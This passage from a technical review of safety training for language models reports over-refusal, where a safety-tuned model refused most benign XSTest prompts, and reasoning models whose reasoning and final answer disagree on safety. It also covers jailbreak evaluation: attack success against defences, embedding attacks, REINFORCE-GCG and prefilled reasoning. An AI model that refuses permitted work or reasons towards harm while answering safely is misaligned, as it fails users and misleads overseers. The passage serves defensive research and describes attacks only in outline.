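On the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement. On Gemma, the two additions contribute more than the data does. The contrastive loss alone adds only about one point on the Llama models, but it adds about three when added to the projection. Chen and colleagues expected the loss to be weak alone, because separating hidden states doesn't stop the harmful gradients from adding up.

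The extra answers did not make the models less safe. With GOAL, Gemma-7B and both Llama models responded safely to 96 or 97 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the same number as with ordinary fine-tuning or slightly more.

Chen and colleagues also reran the method from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which applies its contrastive loss before safety training instead of during it. Llama-2-7B trained this way answered 86.3% of the benign requests, the same share as with their own contrastive loss without the projection, but its MMLU score fell from 46.8% to 44.1%. GOAL left that score unchanged. The two methods differ in more than the timing of the contrastive loss, so the comparison doesn't show that applying it during safety training is better.

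### Pairs that differ only in intent

A boundary-safe training set is more informative if it pairs each benign request with a similar harmful one. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) builds such pairs for political persuasion. Its model, Qwen3-8B, should refuse to write propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election.

Training on harmful political requests alone can make a model refuse safe requests on other subjects. In one version, the model's refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, although these have little to do with political persuasion. The drop in unsafe answers came largely from the model refusing almost anything that looked suspicious.

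López-Ávila and colleagues made pairs by having a generator rewrite each harmful request as a harmful paraphrase and as a benign request on the same topic. They added 4,986 of the benign requests to the training data. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used a KL term to keep its predictions on benign ones close to those of the frozen reference model. For testing, they generated 1,539 more pairs from a separate source of prompts.

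| Held-out pairs | Without benign counterparts in training | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model refused 443 fewer benign requests but missed 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on the type of harm. It seems reasonable for political persuasion, where people disagree about what a model should refuse, but the extra misses would be hard to accept for requests about weapons.

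Other benign data corrected different mistakes. When the benign training answers came from Qwen3-8B itself instead of an outside source, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and unsafe answers rose modestly. An automatic check had also removed refusals from the new answers, so the change of source may not be the only reason for the drop. Another set of 11,955 benign prompts with dangerous-sounding words also reduced refusals on XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets are not perfectly matched, so the exact contribution of each kind of data is uncertain. They tested the paired data only on political persuasion.

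They also train only on the model's output, and their loss never compares the two halves of a pair. The pairs would suit a triplet loss on hidden states. The anchor would be the benign request's new state, the positive would be its original state, and the negative would be the state of its harmful twin. Training would then compare the two requests the model is most likely to confuse. The triplet defence can miss this comparison because it uses a batch mean.

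## Measurements that reveal or hide these failures

Before 2020, many metric learning papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the pairwise contrastive loss from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most of this apparent improvement came from unequal test conditions.

### How unequal tests inflated progress

Networks in this field are usually pretrained on ImageNet. Before any metric learning, the nearest image shows the right bird species for 41.1% of queries with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50. A paper that trains its new loss on ResNet50 and compares it with older GoogleNet results therefore begins almost eight points ahead. Musgrave and colleagues found this mismatch in a widely cited 2017 paper. Other papers changed the embedding size or the way they cropped images.

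The older losses were also at a disadvantage. Many papers copied scores for these losses, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a third as many triplets as there were images in the batch. For a batch of four images from each of eight classes, that is about 10 of the 2,688 possible triplets. The implementation also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

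Most papers had no validation set. They checked accuracy on the test classes throughout training and reported the best value, which rewards lucky fluctuations.

The usual measure of accuracy, the share of queries whose nearest image is correct, was also weak because it leaves out everything below the top result. Wu and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues used it too. If ten images in a collection match a query, a search that returns one of them followed by nine wrong images scores 100%, the same as a search that returns all ten. Musgrave and colleagues recommend MAP@R, which also counts the lower ranks and gives these two searches 10% and 100%. Another common measure, normalized mutual information, gave an untrained network 81.2 out of 100 on product photographs because that dataset has about 20,000 classes.

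### What remained under equal conditions

Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with 13 losses, including one both with and without its own rule for choosing pairs. They tuned each loss on held-out training classes, then repeated the training ten times with the best settings. The table gives MAP@R.

| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained network) | 14.2 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
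| Pairwise contrastive | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| Triplet | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| InfoNCE | 25.1 | 24.4 | 45.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' own loss | 23.1 | 24.2 | 41.8 |
| Best result on each dataset | 26.7 | 28.1 | 47.4 |

The contrastive loss nearly matches the best result on birds and is about three points behind on cars and products. Those two gaps are larger than the margins of error, so some of the progress was real, but it was much less than a doubling.

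In Musgrave and colleagues' comparison, Wu and colleagues' loss does worse than the contrastive loss on all three datasets, although it led by almost 12 points in the original product search test with semi-hard negatives. Musgrave and colleagues left out the distance-weighted selection designed for this loss, so their result does not refute the argument for choosing negatives carefully.

These results weaken one argument for the triplet defence. Simko and colleagues chose a triplet loss partly because, they write, triplet losses and InfoNCE are more effective than the 2006 contrastive loss and have largely replaced it. Under equal conditions, the contrastive loss beat the triplet loss on all three datasets and beat InfoNCE on two. The triplet defence may still be safer than circuit breakers, but that has to be tested on language models.

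### Alignment and uniformity

Search accuracy does not show how a network arranges its embeddings. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proposed two measures for embeddings of length 1. *Alignment* is the average distance between the embeddings of similar inputs, such as two crops of one photograph. *Uniformity* measures how evenly the embeddings of random inputs cover the sphere. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the embeddings of two random inputs, a common version is

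$$U = \log\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-2\|z_1-z_2\|^2}\bigr].$$

A pair at the same point contributes 1 to the average, and a distant pair contributes almost 0, so lower values mean a more even spread. The formula gives these values for some simple arrangements.

| Arrangement of embeddings | Uniformity |
|---|---|
| All at one point (total collapse) | 0 |
| Two equally large classes at opposite points (class collapse) | −0.7 |
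| Evenly around a circle (dimensional collapse) | −1.6 |
| Evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions | −3.9 |

Alignment can't tell these arrangements apart, because the two crops of each photograph could share one embedding in all four.

Wang and Isola provide good evidence that alignment and uniformity both matter. They trained hundreds of networks, and the most accurate ones did well on both measures. When they gave alignment much more weight than uniformity, the network mapped every input to the same vector. They also continued training a network that had poor settings. Improving only one measure lowered its accuracy, while improving both raised it.

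However, neither measure uses class labels. A network could spread its embeddings evenly over the sphere and still mix photographs of Ana with photographs of Ben.

### Why a collapsed space can look perfect

A small average distance between members of the same class doesn't show that a network has separated the classes, because this distance also shrinks when all the points collapse together. Suppose a network places three photographs of Ana and three of Ben on a line. The average distance between photographs of the same person is small if each person's photographs form a separate cluster, but it is also small if all six photographs land at nearly the same point.

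| | Ana | Ben | Average distance within a class | Neighbourhood purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 11, 12 | 1.33 | 100% |
| Nearly collapsed | 0, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.02 | 42% |

Neighbourhood purity is the share of each photograph's nearest neighbours, here the nearest two, that show the same person. The nearly collapsed network looks more than 50 times better on within-class distance, but its purity is close to the 40% expected from random mixing. Dividing all the positions in the separated row by 100 would shrink the distances without changing the purity.

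Mildenberger and colleagues call this purity *class alignment consistency* and compute it over the nearest 5% of embeddings. In their imbalance experiments, the collapsed networks had within-class distances near zero and a purity near 50%. A purity of 50% indicates random mixing only if the two classes are equally common in the evaluation data. If 5% of the examples belonged to the minority class, random mixing would give 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Purity measured on everyday requests to a language model, almost all of them benign, could therefore look high even after a complete collapse.

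Purity also can't detect class collapse, since it is 100% when each class shrinks to its own point. Class collapse does lower the other new measure, *sample alignment accuracy*, which is the fraction of images whose two altered copies lie closer to each other than to any other image. If all photographs of Ana share one embedding, none of them meets this condition.

Mildenberger and colleagues tested which measures predict usefulness by comparing them with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. Across all datasets, purity accounted for 69% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.69$), while the older measures accounted for almost none. Within single datasets, the two new measures had average $R^2$ values of 0.45 and 0.65, and the older ones had averages between 0.15 and 0.3. Purity has a built-in advantage because, like the classifier, it uses the labels to compare one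 class with the other. These results conflict less with Wang and Isola's than they seem to, because Wang and Isola considered alignment and uniformity together, while Mildenberger and colleagues correlated each measure with accuracy separately.

### How far hidden states move

For safety training, Simko and colleagues use the movement ratio mentioned earlier, which compares how far a defence moves a harmful text and its altered versions. They took 159 harmful requests with answers and made ten versions of each, five with random capital letters and five in other languages. None was a rewording in the same language. Let $h_i$ be the original hidden state of text $i$, $h'_i$ its state after safety training, and $A(i)$ the set of altered versions. The *mean minimum distance ratio* is

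$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A(i)}\frac{d(h'_a,\,h_a)}{d(h'_i,\,h_i)},$$

averaged over all layers. If training moves a text by 100 and its altered versions by 90, 80 and 40, the ratio for that text is 0.4. A low ratio means that at least one alteration largely escapes the defence.

| Llama-3-8B | Ratio, Euclidean distance | Ratio, cosine distance | Successful attacks on input vectors (StrongREJECT) |
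|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 | 12 of 41 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 | 16 of 41 |
| A2 (RepBend-like, with a margin) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 3 of 41 |
| Triplet defence | 0.80 | 0.66 | 5 of 41 |

The ratio does not predict how well a defence resists attacks. RepBend has higher ratios than circuit breakers but let more attacks through, and A2 has the same cosine ratio as RepBend but let through far fewer. The attacks in the last column did not use the altered texts, so they test a different kind of robustness. Simko and colleagues did not check how the models answered the altered requests, which would have been the direct test.

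The ratio also has no benign control and doesn't depend on how far the states move overall. A defence that moved every hidden state by the same tiny amount would score 1, and so would a collapsed model that sent every text to one very distant point. Reporting the absolute movement of harmful and benign texts alongside the ratio would reveal both cases.

### Two judges and six attack settings

Measuring behaviour directly avoids this problem but requires a judge. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) built the evaluator in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to score how much useful information an answer gives, because existing evaluators rated jailbreaks as much more effective than people did. HarmBench's classifier only labels an answer as harmful or not.

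The choice between these judges changes which defence looks safer. In Simko and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3-8B, HarmBench's classifier counted fewer successes against RepBend than against circuit breakers, while StrongREJECT counted more. This happened with both the attack on input vectors and REINFORCE-GCG, although the REINFORCE-GCG counts differ by only two requests, which could be chance.

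*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on two datasets. StrongREJECT did well on both, and HarmBench's classifier remained competitive. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy varies greatly with the attack and the attacked model, and is often close to chance. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harder to judge than those of the larger Qwen-3-32B. Two defences that garble text in different ways could therefore cause different numbers of judging errors, even under the same attack. Having people label a sample of answers from each defended model would show how much this difference affects a comparison of the defences.

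The attack settings also matter. The table shows the StrongREJECT results for two of the six settings that Simko and colleagues tried, and the average over all six.

| Successful attacks out of 41 | One setting | Another setting | Average of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |
| RepBend | 1 | 8 | 3.5 |

A researcher who tried only one of these settings could have concluded that either defence was clearly better, depending on the setting. The number of successful attacks against the original model, which has no added defence, also ranged from 10 to 30 across settings. A low success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the same attack also fails often against an undefended model.

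The triplet defence varied less, but more than the paper's text suggests. The text gives 2% for the defence's worst setting, while the full results give 9.8% (4 of 41 requests). The 2% figure is for the version trained with adversarial states.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model's hidden states can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after the model has stopped refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning used harmless data, such as everyday instructions or school mathematics, and no loss on hidden states. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

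Linear probes were trained on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Keeping the probes fixed tests whether the information is still in the same place, whereas retraining them would only have shown that it was still present somewhere.

They read the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, which is the fixed text between the request and the model's answer.

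At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, however, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. Cao and colleagues measured separation as the gap between the two classes' average probe scores, divided by the spread of the scores. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of their original separation at the end of the template, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance rose more kept less separation.

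AUROC, a common score for probes, would have hidden most of this change. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose the class averages start 10 standard deviations apart, then the gap shrinks to 53% of its original size and the spread grows by 30%, the typical changes Cao and colleagues found. The separation falls to about 4.1 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.998, because nearly all harmful requests still score higher than the harmless ones.

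The results again show that how far the hidden states move is a poor guide to behaviour. In the models with weakened refusals, the states at the end of the request had typically moved about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, and some had moved one and a half times that distance. The probes still worked because the movement preserved the separation along the direction they use.

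A probe shows what information the hidden states contain, not whether the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token. The near-perfect separation depends partly on the choice of requests. On requests from other collections, the probes were weaker even in the original models. Models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation on these requests at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template.

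In safety training, a clear gap between harmful and harmless hidden states, like the one Yousefpour and colleagues found after RepBend, is not enough to show that a model will refuse. The gap can also disappear, as it did in the guard model whose class distance fell to zero. Researchers therefore need to measure separation at several tokens and also check the model's answers.

### Before the reasoning and before the answer

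In reasoning models, researchers can also choose whether to measure hidden states just before the reasoning begins or just before the final answer begins. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the last-layer hidden states of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts at both points. They reduced the states to two dimensions and measured the distance between the harmful and benign averages. The last column of the table gives the share of responses to harmful requests in which only the reasoning or only the answer was safe.

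| Model | Distance before reasoning | Distance before the answer | Reasoning and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama-8B | 18.6 | 49.6 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen-14B | 8.5 | 59.1 | 26.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 | 0% |

All three models separate the prompts much less before reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and that the gap explains why a model can reason towards a harmful answer and then refuse. But GPT-oss-20B has a similar gap and no disagreements between its reasoning and its answers, so the gap alone can't explain them.

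The models also did no reasoning between the two measurements, because the researchers reached the answer stage by inserting the marker that starts the answer. The difference must therefore come from the markers and their positions. Reducing the states to two dimensions may exaggerate this difference, because both stages share the same two dimensions, which mostly capture the largest differences in the combined data. A separation before reasoning that lies in other directions would not show up. However, cosine similarities between the full hidden states show the same pattern in the deeper layers.

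The disagreement rate can also hide failures, since a model that reasons and answers harmfully every time would score a perfect 0%. When attackers supplied the beginning of the Qwen model's reasoning, the share of its reasoning that recognised and rejected the harm fell from 65.8% to 32.9%, and the share of safe answers fell from 61.0% to 53.7%. Yet the disagreement rate improved slightly, from 26.2% to 25.6%.

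### Choosing a measurement for each failure

The four methods that train hidden states treat harmful and benign text differently, so researchers should measure each class separately and compare the results with the frozen reference model's. For example, low uniformity scores are desirable for benign text, but RMU aims for high scores on harmful text.

| Failure | Measurement that would detect it | Measurement that can miss it |
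|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | Uniformity; general knowledge tests | Within-class distance; distance ratio |
| Class collapse | Sample alignment accuracy; attacks using a kind of harm left out of training | Neighbourhood purity; results on the kinds of harm in training |
| Dimensional collapse | Entropy of the singular values | Rank |
| Distances that grow without limit | Length of hidden states during training; tests with long written answers | Cosine distance; multiple-choice tests |
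| Class imbalance | Purity on balanced data; attack success rate for each kind of harm | Purity on unbalanced data; average attack success rate |
| Wrong labels | Over-refusal after retraining with a known share of wrong labels | Tests that contain the same labelling errors |
| Poor choice of hard examples | Attack success rate and over-refusal together, over several training runs | Attack success rate alone |
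| Benign requests close to harmful ones | Over-refusal on boundary-safe requests from a source not used in training | Over-refusal on everyday requests |
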